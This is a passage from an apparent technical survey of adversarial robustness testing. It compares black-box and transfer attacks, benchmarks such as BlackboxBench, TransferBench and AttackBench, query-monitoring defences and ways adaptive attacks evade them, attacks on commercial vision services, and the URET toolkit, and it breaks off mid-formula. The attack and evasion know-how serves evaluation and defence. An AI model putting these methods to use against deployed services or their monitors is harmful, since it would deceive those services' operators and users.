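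In many comparisons, the new attack also has more information than its rivals. ODS-RGF, a hybrid attack that takes its search directions from surrogates, needed about half as many queries as Square Attack, which uses no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest way they could. Their Hybrid-Square tries a transfer attack first and runs Square Attack only on the images where that fails.

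| Attack | Uses surrogates | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | Yes | 100% | 117 |

The transfer step probably accounts for nearly all of the reduction in queries. If each image that needed a search took the usual 2,317 queries, an average of 117 means that about 95% of images needed no search.

Transfer attacks have no queries to count, so researchers usually compare them after a fixed number of iterations on the surrogate. Suya and colleagues argue that attackers care about time instead. They ran targeted attacks on a DenseNet-201 network, first for 100 iterations and then for 30 minutes per batch of images. SMI-FGSM did slightly better than MIDI-FGSM, which adds momentum and random resizing to the basic iterative method, when both ran for 100 iterations. MIDI-FGSM did better when both had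 the same amount of time, because it is nearly twice as fast. Its success rate also rose from under 20% to nearly 80% with enough iterations, so stopping at the customary 40 makes it look far weaker than it is.

However, an attacker will find it hard to know when to stop. The attacks fooled the surrogates on every image almost immediately, while success on the target was still rising. On an adversarially trained target, success peaked after about ten iterations even though the loss on the surrogate kept rising. A tester who checks the target after every iteration and reports the peak may overstate the threat, because an attacker with no query access has no way to find that peak.

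### BlackboxBench: 59 attacks in common pipelines

Zheng and colleagues implemented 29 query-based and 30 transfer-based attacks and ran 14,950 evaluations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Each evaluation tests one attack on one target model in one setting. The settings cover targeted and untargeted attacks under the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

BlackboxBench splits attacks into interchangeable blocks, whereas ART gives each attack its own class. A query attack chooses a starting point, queries the target, generates a change and checks whether to accept it, then repeats the last three steps. A transfer attack transforms the image, calculates a gradient on the surrogate, turns the gradient into a direction and takes a step. Two attacks then differ only in the blocks their inventors changed, which removes some of the differences caused by how they were programmed. A tester can also combine the transformation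 from one attack with the gradient calculation from another.

The published overview uses a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet as the target of the query attacks and as the surrogate for the transfer attacks. Zheng and colleagues found these to be the strongest:

| What the target returns | Strongest attack | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | CISA | Takes approximate gradients from a surrogate |
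| All scores | MCG | Combines surrogates with queries |
| Nothing, any wrong answer counts | SIA | Applies several transformations to each image |
| Nothing, one chosen answer counts | Bayesian Attack | Fine-tunes the surrogate before the attack |

Both winning query attacks use surrogates, as does PRGF, which came close to MCG. By the reasoning of Suya and colleagues, MCG ranks above Square Attack partly because it had more information, so Hybrid-Square would be a fairer comparison. The results within each category are more useful to a tester with no suitable surrogate. Among random-search attacks, Square Attack was the best with scores and RayS the best with labels.

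Zheng and colleagues also tried 98 pairings of 15 transfer attacks. The strongest pairing combined SIA with a plain average of several surrogates' logits and succeeded on 78.5% of images. Replacing the plain average with the more elaborate method of Chen and colleagues lowered the success rate to 77.1%.

The target models ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, a Vision Transformer, resisted query-based attacks better than the older ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to smoother decision boundaries. CANARY ranked its Vision Transformer only eleventh of 15 against black-box attacks. The disagreement may come from the tests rather than the models, because CANARY used different attacks and no common perturbation budget.

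### TransferBench and the value of a few queries

Brau and colleagues tested hybrid attacks that claim high success with only a few queries. They compared eight, published between 2019 and 2025, which had used between 3 and 20 surrogates. They argue that the original experiments had three faults:

- the surrogates were too similar to the target;
- the targets were not robust;
- nobody had checked whether the queries helped.

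In BASES, for example, the attacker chooses a weight $w_j$ for each surrogate $f_j$ and finds

$$x'(w) = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_p \leq \varepsilon} \sum_j w_j\, L(f_j(x'), y).$$

The attacker then sends $x'(w)$ to the target, uses the output to adjust the weights, and repeats. To test whether the adjustment matters, Brau and colleagues added baselines that never change the weights. One gives every surrogate equal weight and queries the target only to check whether the attack has worked yet.

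*TransferBench* covers 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Some use surrogates from the target's architecture family, some use surrogates from other families, and some use a robust target. All attacks within a setting have the same query budget.

Brau and colleagues report that adjusting the weights never beat the plain average. Success depended mostly on which surrogates the attacker had. It was high when they came from the same family as the target and dropped sharply otherwise. The existing methods did worse than the baselines in every scenario, and none solved the problem of attacking robust models.

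These results contradict the claim that the hybrids are efficient because of their queries. The three-query average reported for BASES may be correct for its original targets, but it doesn't show that the reweighting was responsible. With 20 surrogates, a few are likely to resemble the target, and a plain average might have worked almost as quickly. The two-input model suggests why reweighting fails in the hard cases. If every surrogate has a positive weight on $x_2$ and the target's is negative, any weighted average of the surrogates (with weights of zero or more) has the wrong sign on $x_2$, however many queries are used to choose the weights.

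Despite TransferBench's results, queries can be useful in large numbers. Square Attack uses thousands and can break a model even when the attacker has no surrogate for it. The results are also compatible with BlackboxBench's on the value of surrogates, because a surrogate can make a long query search more effective even if adding a few queries to a surrogate-based attack helps little. A tester who can make only a few queries should probably use them to check several different transfer attempts.

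The shortage of robust targets affects other black-box research too. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran 13 black-box attacks on models with modern defences. The attacks had limited success even against basic adversarial training. Models that resisted white-box attacks also tended to resist black-box ones, as we would expect from the ordering argument in the introduction when the white-box test is sound.

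### NATTACK as a universal test

If a black-box attack worked on every model, testers could use it regardless of access and wouldn't have to repair gradients for each new defence. NATTACK, the strongest score-based attack in the Tsinghua benchmark, is a good candidate. Li, Li and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *NATTACK* as a single algorithm for attacking all kinds of defence.

To learn where harmful changes are likely to lie, NATTACK keeps a centre $\mu$ and repeats these steps:

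1. Draw 300 random points around $\mu$.
2. Convert each one into a valid image and pull it back inside the perturbation budget.
3. Query the model and calculate a loss $f_i$ for each image, which reaches zero when the image fools the model.
4. Rescale the 300 losses to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and move the centre towards the points with the lowest losses.

The update is

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu - \frac{\eta}{b\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\hat f_i\,u_i,$$

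where $b$ is 300, $u_i$ is the random draw for point $i$, $\hat f_i$ is its rescaled loss and $\eta$ is the step size. The attack runs for up to 600 rounds, or 180,000 queries per image.

NATTACK looks much like the gradient estimate of Ilyas and colleagues, but the differences in detail affect the success rate. Against thermometer encoding with adversarial training, the earlier attack succeeded 42.3% of the time. Pulling the points back inside the budget before the query, instead of afterwards, raised success to 54.7%. Adding the conversion into valid images raised it to 83.3%, and also rescaling the losses raised it to 90.9%. NATTACK reached 91.2%.

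Li and colleagues tested NATTACK on 13 defences and compared it with BPDA, the gradient repair of Athalye and colleagues. NATTACK did better on seven defences, tied on three and did worse on two. (They had no BPDA result for the thirteenth, RSE.) Some of the success rates were:

| Defence | Data | BPDA (white-box) | NATTACK (scores only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 46.9% | 47.9% |
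| Bayesian network with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 48.3% | 75.3% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 76.1% | 91.2% |
| Adversarial training with a generator network | CIFAR-10 | 48.9% | 98.3% |
| RSE | CIFAR-10 | – | 100% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 100% | 96.5% |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet | 100% | 95.5% |

The large gaps reflect BPDA's weaknesses as much as NATTACK's strengths. On the generator-network defence, BPDA missed adversarial examples for about half the images. BPDA depends on the tester finding the step that spoils the gradient and choosing a good substitute for it. NATTACK samples widely enough that a bad gradient at one point hardly affects the result.

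On plain adversarial training, where gradients are reliable, NATTACK's lead shrinks to one point, and Li and colleagues based that result on only 1,000 images. AutoAttack, a stronger white-box attack, does better than NATTACK. Its figures for Mądry's network in the previous section amount to a success rate of 49.5% on the images the network had classified correctly. That network appears to be the same one Li and colleagues tested, or a very similar one.

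NATTACK is a good check on a white-box test, but it can't replace one. Its result depends on the query budget. It broke RSE completely in Li and colleagues' tests but left it with 48.6% accuracy in the Tsinghua benchmark, which allowed 20,000 queries, a ninth as many. Li and colleagues also adjusted the step size and the number of samples when the standard settings failed on an image, so the algorithm was not quite the same for every defence. NATTACK also needs scores, so it can't test a service that returns only labels.

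Transferring adversarial examples between networks does not avoid these limits. Most examples that Li and colleagues made for one defended network failed on the others, and examples transferred more easily from defended networks to ordinary ones than in the opposite direction.

### Tests on deployed services

Commercial services add practical obstacles. Ilyas and colleagues made the first targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, which returned up to ten labels per image. The number of labels varied between queries, the scores did not add up to one, and Google had not published a list of possible labels. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) reports a successful attack on the same service in about 400 queries, using several surrogates.

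Query rate limits slow attacks but don't stop them. According to *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025), Microsoft's Azure Face service allows 20 requests a minute on its free tier and 10 a second by default on paid tiers. At the paid rate, 11,550 queries take 19 minutes and 2.7 million take about three days. On the free tier, the smaller number takes almost ten hours and the larger about 94 days.

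Published success rates may not hold for cloud services. *Do Not Overestimate Black-box Attacks* (2022) notes that earlier studies reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, mostly against models running on the researchers' own computers. The same kinds of attack worked less well in the paper's direct tests on cloud services. The paper attributes the difference to several common mistakes in earlier experiments.

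More recent attacks do succeed on real services, with caveats about how success was counted. *S4ST* (2024) describes a targeted transfer attack on services from Google, Microsoft and Baidu, using 500 adversarial examples for each. It succeeded 69.6% of the time with a single ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 91.7% with several surrogates. An attempt counted as a success if the chosen label, or one with an equivalent meaning, appeared anywhere in the service's list of labels. This is easier than changing a classifier's top answer, because the correct label could still be on the list. The successes were not accidents, since unaltered images sent to Baidu never produced the chosen label.

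*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports a label-only attack that outperformed ADBA, its strongest rival, on four services at every budget tested. The researchers left out all other rivals because the queries were too expensive. Cost is a general problem for this kind of test, and services can change without notice, so a later team may be unable to repeat it. (Transfer attacks also work on commercial models that describe images in words. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, report success rates above 90% on several of OpenAI's.)

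### Defences that watch the queries

A query attack sends a service hundreds or thousands of nearly identical images, which ordinary users rarely do. A stateful defence keeps a record of past queries and looks for this pattern. In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues examine three recent stateful defences.

AdvQDet converts each image into a list of numbers that describes its content, then compares that list with those from earlier queries. If the new list is too similar to an earlier one, AdvQDet flags the query and repeats the answer it gave before, so the attacker learns nothing. AdvQDet reports detecting an attack after about three queries. QPA links similar queries into graphs and looks for suspicious ones. It takes 17.8 queries on average to detect Square Attack. GWAD examines how each query differs from the one before,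 since every attack has a characteristic way of changing its images.

The AdvQDet paper estimates that storing the record would take 95 gigabytes for a million users with 100 queries each. QPA clears its record every 24 hours. False alarms are another problem, because a user might innocently upload several photographs of the same scene. The AdvQDet paper does not report how often its detector raises false alarms.

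Adaptive attacks have repeatedly got past stateful defences, including the three that Ali and colleagues tested, despite developers' repeated claims of complete or near-complete protection. Combining the defences with random changes to the input cut attack success by up to 26.5%. For future tests, Ali and colleagues recommend measuring false alarms, adding ℓ∞ attacks, trying several perturbation budgets, allowing repeated attempts and designing an attack for the particular defence.

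A stateful defence monitors queries but leaves the classifier unchanged, which complicates comparisons of white-box and black-box results. A tester with the weights can search for adversarial examples offline, where the monitor records nothing. If PGD breaks 95% of images and a monitored query attack breaks 5%, both figures can be right, because PGD tests only the network while the query attack tests the whole service. A transfer attack that needs only one submission gives the monitor no sequence of queries to detect. Ali and colleagues note that nobody has systematically tested stateful defences against transfer attacks, which the defences were never designed to stop.

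## AttackBench and minimum-norm ensembles: measuring how close a test comes to the worst case

A robust accuracy of 70% can come from a strong model or a weak attack, and the figure alone doesn't show which. AutoAttack makes a weak test less likely by running four attacks, but the tester still has no estimate of what all four missed. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) proposed comparing each attack with the best result that any attack in a large pool achieves on the same images. Scionis and colleagues later used this measure to choose combinations of attacks that come close to the pool's best result with a fixed amount of computation.

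### Minimum-norm attacks and the attack frontier

Both projects rely on minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that makes the model wrong:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p \quad\text{subject to}\quad \arg\max_i f_i(x+\delta)\neq y .$$

The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN), for example, searches within a radius that it shrinks after a success and expands after a failure. One run of attack $a$ on image $x$ gives a distance $d_a(x)$.

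The attack frontier takes the smallest distance that any attack in the pool $\mathcal{A}$ found for each image:

$$d_{a^*}(x)=\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}} d_a(x).$$

Let $\rho_a(\varepsilon)$ be the robustness curve under attack $a$, and let $\varepsilon_{\min}$ be the budget at which the frontier's curve reaches zero. The area under the robustness curve (AUREC) is

$$\operatorname{AUREC}_a=\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\min}}\rho_a(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon .$$

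A stronger attack has a smaller area. The Attack Optimality Index (AOI), which Cinà and colleagues simply call optimality, compares the area an attack removes with the area the frontier removes:

$$\operatorname{AOI}(a)=\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min}-\operatorname{AUREC}_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min}-\operatorname{AUREC}_{a^*}} ,$$

where $\rho(0)$ is the accuracy on clean images. An attack that matches the frontier on every image scores 1, and one that finds nothing scores 0.

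Take four images that the model classifies correctly:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | AUREC | AOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.86 |
| Attack B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.86 |
| Frontier | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2.25 | 1 |

The frontier's curve reaches zero at 4, so the full rectangle has an area of 1 × 4 = 4. Each attack removes 1.5 of it and the frontier removes 1.75, so each attack has an AOI of 1.5/1.75 ≈ 0.86. Running both attacks and keeping the better result for each image gives an AOI of 1. At a budget of 1.5, measured robust accuracy would be 75% with either attack alone and 50% with both.

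The areas in the table are the average distances, with any attack distance above $\varepsilon_{\min}$ counted as $\varepsilon_{\min}$. This makes the AOI easy to compute, but also sensitive to a single very robust image. If both attacks needed a change of 40 instead of 4 on the last image, each would still overstate robust accuracy by 25 points at a budget of 1.5, but its AOI would rise from 0.86 to 28.5/28.75 ≈ 0.99. An attack can therefore have an AOI of 99% and still greatly overstate robust accuracy at the budget a tester cares about.

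### What AttackBench found about implementations

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six libraries and from the original researchers' code. They wrapped each model in an object that counts forward and backward passes, and allowed each attack 2,000 passes per image. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns correct predictions and zero gradients, so the program can finish but gets no more useful information from the model. The wrapper also saves the smallest successful change found during the run, because some implementations return their last result even when an earlier one was better.

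Attacks such as Auto-PGD need a fixed perturbation budget, so AttackBench searches for the smallest budget at which they succeed. It doubles the budget after a failure and halves it after a success until it has an upper and a lower limit, then narrows the gap by binary search. The search takes ten runs of about 200 forward and backward passes each, or 100 steps of gradient descent.

Auto-PGD shows how much results can vary between implementations of the same attack:

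| Data and norm | Higher AOI | Lower AOI |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 90.9% (original code) | 26% (ART) |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 95.9% (AdvLib) | 36.2% (original code) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 97.0% (AdvLib) | 39.1% (original code) |

The difference in the first row comes from a default setting. ART starts the attack from five random points and the original from one, so ART uses up its passes before it tries the smaller budgets. A tester who ran ART's version at a single budget without a limit on passes would avoid this problem. For ImageNet, Cinà and colleagues point out that the original code uses cross-entropy while AdvLib uses the difference-of-logits-ratio loss. This may not fully explain the difference, since the original code scored 97.5% on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞.

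AttackBench also reports coding errors, such as Foolbox's FMN crashing under ℓ0. One entry in its results looks like an error in the benchmark itself. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network under ℓ2, the TorchAttacks version of Auto-PGD made one forward pass and no backward passes, so it never searched for an adversarial example. Its 5.2% success rate presumably comes from images the network already misclassified. By the formula, its AOI should be about 0, but the published figure is 66.2%. Scores for implementations with low success rates are therefore hard to trust. This matters less for the top-ranked attacks, most of which succeeded on nearly every image.

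No attack reached 100% on average across the models. Targeted Auto-PGD did best under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, at 97.6%, so even there a combination of attacks would do better than any single attack.

### How far the frontier is from the true minimum

The frontier is only an upper bound on the smallest harmful change. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, checked how loose such a bound is on networks small enough to solve exactly. They ran a pool of seven attacks, one of which was random noise, on about 2,300 images from each of two datasets, then used a solver to find the true minimum.

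The pool's distances were on average 4.09% too large on handwritten digits and 2.21% too large on CIFAR-10. For 98.4% of the CIFAR-10 images, the error was less than one brightness step. The errors hardly changed when Marro and Lombardi used a faster set of attack parameters.

These results are encouraging, but they cover easy cases. The networks had between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, and none had a defence that deliberately masks gradients. Marro and Lombardi also left out 12% of the digit images and 16% of the CIFAR-10 images because the solver could not establish an exact minimum, and the attacks may have done worse on those. The whole process took about 45,000 processor-core hours. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case in a reasonable time, so nobody can run the same check on a large ImageNet model.

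### Choosing attacks under a query budget

Running the whole pool on every new model would take a lot of computation, so Scionis and colleagues look for a small ensemble that comes close to the pool's frontier. They count each forward or backward pass as one query and limit each attack run to 1,000 queries. The pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks, including a new version of Auto-PGD that avoids the ten-run search by adjusting its radius during the run. Random restarts and runs aimed at a particular wrong class are separate options.

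A greedy algorithm builds the ensemble:

1. Start with no queries assigned to any attack.
2. Consider every way of giving one attack more queries, in steps of 100.
3. For each option, divide the gain in average AOI by the number of added queries.
4. Apply the option with the highest ratio, and repeat until the budget runs out or nothing helps.

In the four-image example, suppose attack A needs 500 queries and attack B needs 200. Either would raise the AOI from 0 to 0.86, so the algorithm first picks B, which needs fewer queries. It then adds A, which raises the AOI by only 0.14 because it improves on B for just one image.

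Scionis and colleagues used 17 models to choose their ensembles and 13 others to test them, with 1,000 images for each model and norm. They set limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. The larger ensembles contain the smaller ones, so a tester can extend a short test without starting again. Under ℓ∞, the smallest ensemble uses 2,400 of its 4,000 queries on the new Auto-PGD with the difference-of-logits-ratio loss. This agrees with Croce and Hein's finding that Auto-PGD with that loss was the most dependable part of AutoAttack.

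The table shows the number of held-out defences, out of 13, on which the ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack, first over the whole curve and then at the standard budget.

| Norm | AOI: 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | Robust accuracy: 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 9 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The ℓ2 result is the most convincing. With 12,000 queries, the ensemble's robust accuracy was on average 1.5 points lower than AutoAttack's. On one ImageNet model it was 15.5% against 20.3%, so AutoAttack had missed adversarial examples for at least 4.8% of the images. (Under ℓ0, where AutoAttack offers no comparison, the largest ensemble's AOI was between 98.1% and 99.8%.)

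Under ℓ∞, the norm that most leaderboards use, AutoAttack was still 0.2 points stronger on average at the standard budget. It also used fewer queries, averaging at most 6,691 per image on any held-out model, because it stops attacking an image once it succeeds. But the ensemble's 12,000 queries give the whole curve, whereas AutoAttack has to run again for each budget.

The AOI comparison probably favours the ensembles slightly. AutoAttack returns no minimum distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. Where a robustness curve flattens out, a straight line between two points lies above it, which enlarges AutoAttack's area and lowers its AOI. This could matter because many of the differences are around one percentage point or less. The robust accuracy columns don't have this problem, but they favour AutoAttack in another way, because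 the greedy algorithm optimised the ensembles for the whole curve.

### How far rankings move with ε

Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten budgets and found that 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the ranking under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet defences moved at least two under ℓ∞. Some of this movement is probably unimportant, since nearly every model's accuracy is close to zero at very large budgets. Under ℓ∞, they saw only one pair of models change order beyond the standard budget, so most of the other changes under that norm must happen at smaller budgets, where accuracy on clean images has more influence.

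Rankings also reverse well within the usual range of perturbation budgets. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) compares four robust training methods on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training ranked first at 1/255, with 62% robust accuracy, but third at 4/255 and last at 8/255, with 8%. Risse and colleagues also prove that for any two disjoint sets of budgets, it is possible to construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other at every budget in the second. Of the 22 conference papers on robustness that they checked, 12 reported only one budget.

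Rankings of attacks have the same weakness. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) found in *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks* that curves for gradient-based, score-based and decision-based attacks cross, so two papers can report opposite rankings and both be correct. They too recommend comparing areas under the curves.

For models, Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index (DOI). They first build a defence frontier, which takes for each image the largest distance that any model in the comparison achieves. A model's score is its own area divided by the frontier's:

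$$\operatorname{DOI}(f)=\frac{\operatorname{AUREC}(f)}{\operatorname{AUREC}_{\text{def}}}.$$

Suppose model M fails at distances 1, 1, 3 and 4 on four images, and model N fails at 2 on all of them. The defence frontier is 2, 2, 3, 4, with an area of 2.75. M's DOI is 2.25/2.75 ≈ 0.82 and N's is 2/2.75 ≈ 0.73. But at a budget of 1.5, N classifies all four images correctly and M only two, so a developer who expects changes of up to 1.5 should choose N despite its lower DOI.

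Something similar happened in the real comparison. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, a model trained against ℓ∞ changes kept 70.3% accuracy at the standard budget, and a model trained against three norms kept 58.9%. Their curves cross at a larger budget, and the second model has a slightly higher DOI, at 60.4% to 59.5%. The DOI avoids the need to choose one budget by weighting all budgets equally, but that weighting is also a choice. Scionis and colleagues accept that an area doesn't show at which budgets a model is strong.

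All the models' DOI scores share a denominator, so the DOI ranks the models by average distance. Adding a stronger model to the comparison can lower the other scores but can't change the order of the existing models. The order was also fairly stable across query budgets, staying the same in six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset. It was much less stable across norms. The model ranked first on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ was in the bottom half under each of the other three.

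### What a pool of gradient attacks can miss

The AOI compares attacks only with each other, so it can't reveal a failure that they all share. Every gradient is zero on the rounding defence from the introduction, so no attack in the pool would find an adversarial example except from a lucky starting point. The frontier would then show a model that never fails, and each attack would match that frontier perfectly.

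AttackBench includes a real defence of this kind, the same one used in the Xiao model from Croce and Hein's tests. FAB eventually fooled this network on 97.4% of images under ℓ∞, but its changes were so large that its AOI was only 0.8%. AdvLib's Auto-PGD scored 95.8%, but that score may be misleading, because the network's true frontier may be well below the one that the gradient attacks found. The pool contains no score-based attack, and on the Xiao model one such attack, Square Attack, broke many images that the gradient attacks had missed.

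*RayS* (2020) describes an attack that uses only the model's predicted labels. The attack reduced the accuracy of one defence, Sensible Adversarial Training, to 42.5%, about 20 points lower than PGD did and 15 points lower than the Carlini–Wagner attack did. If the Carlini–Wagner attack broke every image that PGD did, a pool of those two gradient attacks would have overstated the model's robustness by at least 15 points.

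Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their ensembles don't faithfully evaluate defences with masked gradients or non-differentiable steps. This weakens their suggestion to reject a new defence after 4,000 queries if its curve already lies below an established defence's curve at 12,000. They are right that more queries can only lower the new curve, but the established defence's curve is an upper bound too. If that defence masks its gradients, its true curve could be the lower of the two, and the tester would have rejected the better model. The shortcut is sound only if the established defence has already been tested thoroughly with a wider pool of attacks.

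### A frontier for each level of access

A black-box attacker can't make about half of the queries that Scionis and colleagues count, because those are backward passes, which need the weights. The 4,000-query ensemble therefore takes roughly 2,000 gradient steps. An attacker who replaced each gradient with an estimate from 50 samples would need at least 100,000 predictions per image. At the price in the introduction, a test on 1,000 images would cost about $240,000.

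A separate frontier for each level of access would need its own pool of attacks and budget. The label-only frontier would be the easiest to build, because most label-only attacks already minimise distance. RayS searches over directions that shift every pixel value up or down by the same amount, and uses binary search to measure the distance to the boundary in each. *RayS* reports the average of this distance over all test images, which is essentially the area under the robustness curve. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* explains that ADBA, a later attack, saves queries by comparing directions without measuring every distance exactly.

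When a tester has access to the model's output scores, the main difficulty is that strong attacks such as Square Attack work within a fixed perturbation budget. A tester could repeat them at ten budgets, as AttackBench does with Auto-PGD, but this would require either several times as many queries or shorter runs. A native minimum-norm version would be better, and Scionis and colleagues have shown that Auto-PGD can be converted into one.

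Transfer attacks without queries fit this method less well. A tester could scale a transferred perturbation until it only just fools the target, but this requires the target's outputs, which the attacker would not see. A fairer test fixes the perturbation budget in advance and allows one attempt per image. Each budget then needs its own attack and gives one point on a curve.

The pools should also be nested. If the score-based pool includes every label-only attack, and the white-box pool includes both, each with at least the same number of queries, then for every image

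$$d_{\text{white-box}}(x)\leq d_{\text{scores}}(x)\leq d_{\text{labels}}(x).$$

The gaps would show how much each kind of access helps an attacker against that model. They would depend on the query limits, so the tester should repeat the comparison at several limits. Wu and colleagues similarly treat the number of queries as a third dimension alongside distance and success rate. A single query count may not be enough even for label-only attacks. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) points out that some queries can have worse consequences for an attacker than others. An image that a content filter flags might put the attacker's account at risk, while one that passes costs only the normal fee.

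Adding black-box attacks to the pool is simple in principle, because computing the frontier requires only a distance for each image. Scionis and colleagues say the only remaining requirement is a more general unit for queries. Separate limits on forward and backward passes would probably be enough, with the backward limit set to zero for black-box pools.

### RDI: a score without an attack

The fastest alternative skips the search for adversarial examples. *RDI* (2025) introduced the Robustness Difference Index, which compares the distances between classes with the spread inside each class. The index, which Auto-ART later adopted, took 4.4 seconds to compute on average, compared with 133 seconds for PGD.

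According to the paper, the measurements come from the model's penultimate layer, but each vector has one entry per class. If these vectors are the raw class scores, a tester could compute the RDI for any service that returns them, without access to its model's internal layers.

On all five image datasets, the RDI ranked the ordinary networks in exactly the same order as their average accuracy under four attacks. But the attacks were weak. On CIFAR-10, PGD took ten steps of 0.0025, so it could change a pixel by at most 0.025, a quarter of the 0.1 budget. That budget is more than three times the usual 8/255, at which white-box BIM reduced the undefended network's accuracy to zero in the Tsinghua benchmark. In the RDI test, PGD failed on 9% to 27% of its attempts. A properly configured attack would probably have reduced the accuracy of all six CIFAR-10 networks to zero or near zero, leaving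 no order for the RDI to predict.

The RDI rose after adversarial training in almost every case, so it may be useful for monitoring a model during training or for deciding which of several similar models to attack first. It can't replace an attack because it gives each model a single score regardless of the norm or perturbation budget, and the best CIFAR-10 model under ℓ∞ can rank in the bottom half under ℓ1.

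## URET: one tool for inputs other than images

The attacks described so far make small changes to an image's pixel values. Almost any such change gives another valid image, so a norm is enough to limit the changes. Other inputs have stricter rules. A category in a table has no in-between values, a domain name may contain only certain characters, and a program must still run after it is changed.

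In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that ignore these rules against a network-intrusion classifier with two numerical inputs and two categories in one-hot form. The Boundary attack and HopSkipJump made it label every malicious connection as harmless, a success rate of 100%. But the changed rows were impossible. In one HopSkipJump run, columns that should have held 0 or 1 reached 247,739. When Silva and colleagues weighted each result by how plausible the row was, the success rate fell to 0.14%. A2PM, an attack that follows the table's rules, succeeded 84.53% of the time, so the classifier was still fragile.

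### Where the gradient stops

Eykholt, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *URET*, present IBM's Universal Robustness Evaluation Toolkit, which they built to attack classifiers with any type of input. They distinguish the object, such as a program file, from the feature vector, the list of numbers that a feature extractor computes from the object and passes to the model. If $z$ is the object, $\varphi$ the extractor and $h$ the model's score, a gradient attack on the object would need

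$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial z} = \frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial \varphi}{\partial z}, \qquad x = \varphi(z).$$

A tester with the weights can compute the first factor. The second factor doesn't exist if the extractor counts letters or lists the libraries that a program imports. White-box access to the model therefore doesn't give white-box access to the whole system, even if the tester has the extractor's code. PGD can find an adversarial feature vector, but not a file that produces it, and such a file may not exist.

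The workaround that Athalye and colleagues used for rounding rarely helps here, because it requires a step whose output is close to its input. For example, a step that takes a domain name and computes its proportion of vowels outputs a number, which isn't close to the original text.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, use the term problem-space attack for one that changes the object itself. Such an attack rarely changes only the features the attacker has in mind. Adding a call to a system function, for instance, also means adding its parameters and whatever code it depends on. If $\delta$ is the intended change to the features and $T$ the change to the object, the result is

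$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ stands for the side effects. These can help or hurt the attack, and the attacker usually can't calculate them in advance.

### How URET searches

URET treats every possible input as a point in a graph and every permitted transformation as an edge from one point to another. The search starts at the original input and follows edges until the model gives a wrong answer or the budget runs out. The budget can be a maximum number of transformations, which replaces ε. The user chooses a scoring function, a ranking method and a search algorithm.

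The scoring function measures how promising an input is. URET has two:

- Classifier loss uses the model's output. An input scores higher as the model's answer gets worse.
- Feature distance compares the input's features with an adversarial feature vector that another attack has already found. An input scores higher as its features get closer to that target.

The ranking method determines which transformations to try from the current input. Brute force applies every transformation and scores the results. A lookup table stores the average effect of each transformation on some training inputs, which saves time but does not account for the current input. Model-guided ranking uses a reinforcement-learning model to predict which transformations will help. Random ranking serves as a baseline.

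The two search algorithms are beam search and simulated annealing. Beam search keeps the few best inputs from each round and continues from those. Simulated annealing tries random sequences of transformations until it reaches its time limit, and becomes less likely to accept a worse input as time passes.

With classifier loss, URET is a score-based attack, so it also works on decision trees, which have no useful gradient. Feature distance combines white-box and black-box methods. PGD uses the model's gradient to find a target feature vector, then a gradient-free search looks for a real object near it. HopSkipJump can also find the target using only the model's labels, but the tester must be able to send feature vectors straight to the model. If a public service accepts only files, the tester would have to find the target on a surrogate model.

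### A domain name in both scoring modes

Some malware finds its control server by generating many random-looking domain names, one of which leads to the server. Suppose a simple detector uses the share of vowels in a name, $v$, and the number of characters divided by ten, $\ell$. It flags the name as machine-generated when

$$s = 0.5 + 0.5\,\ell - 2v$$

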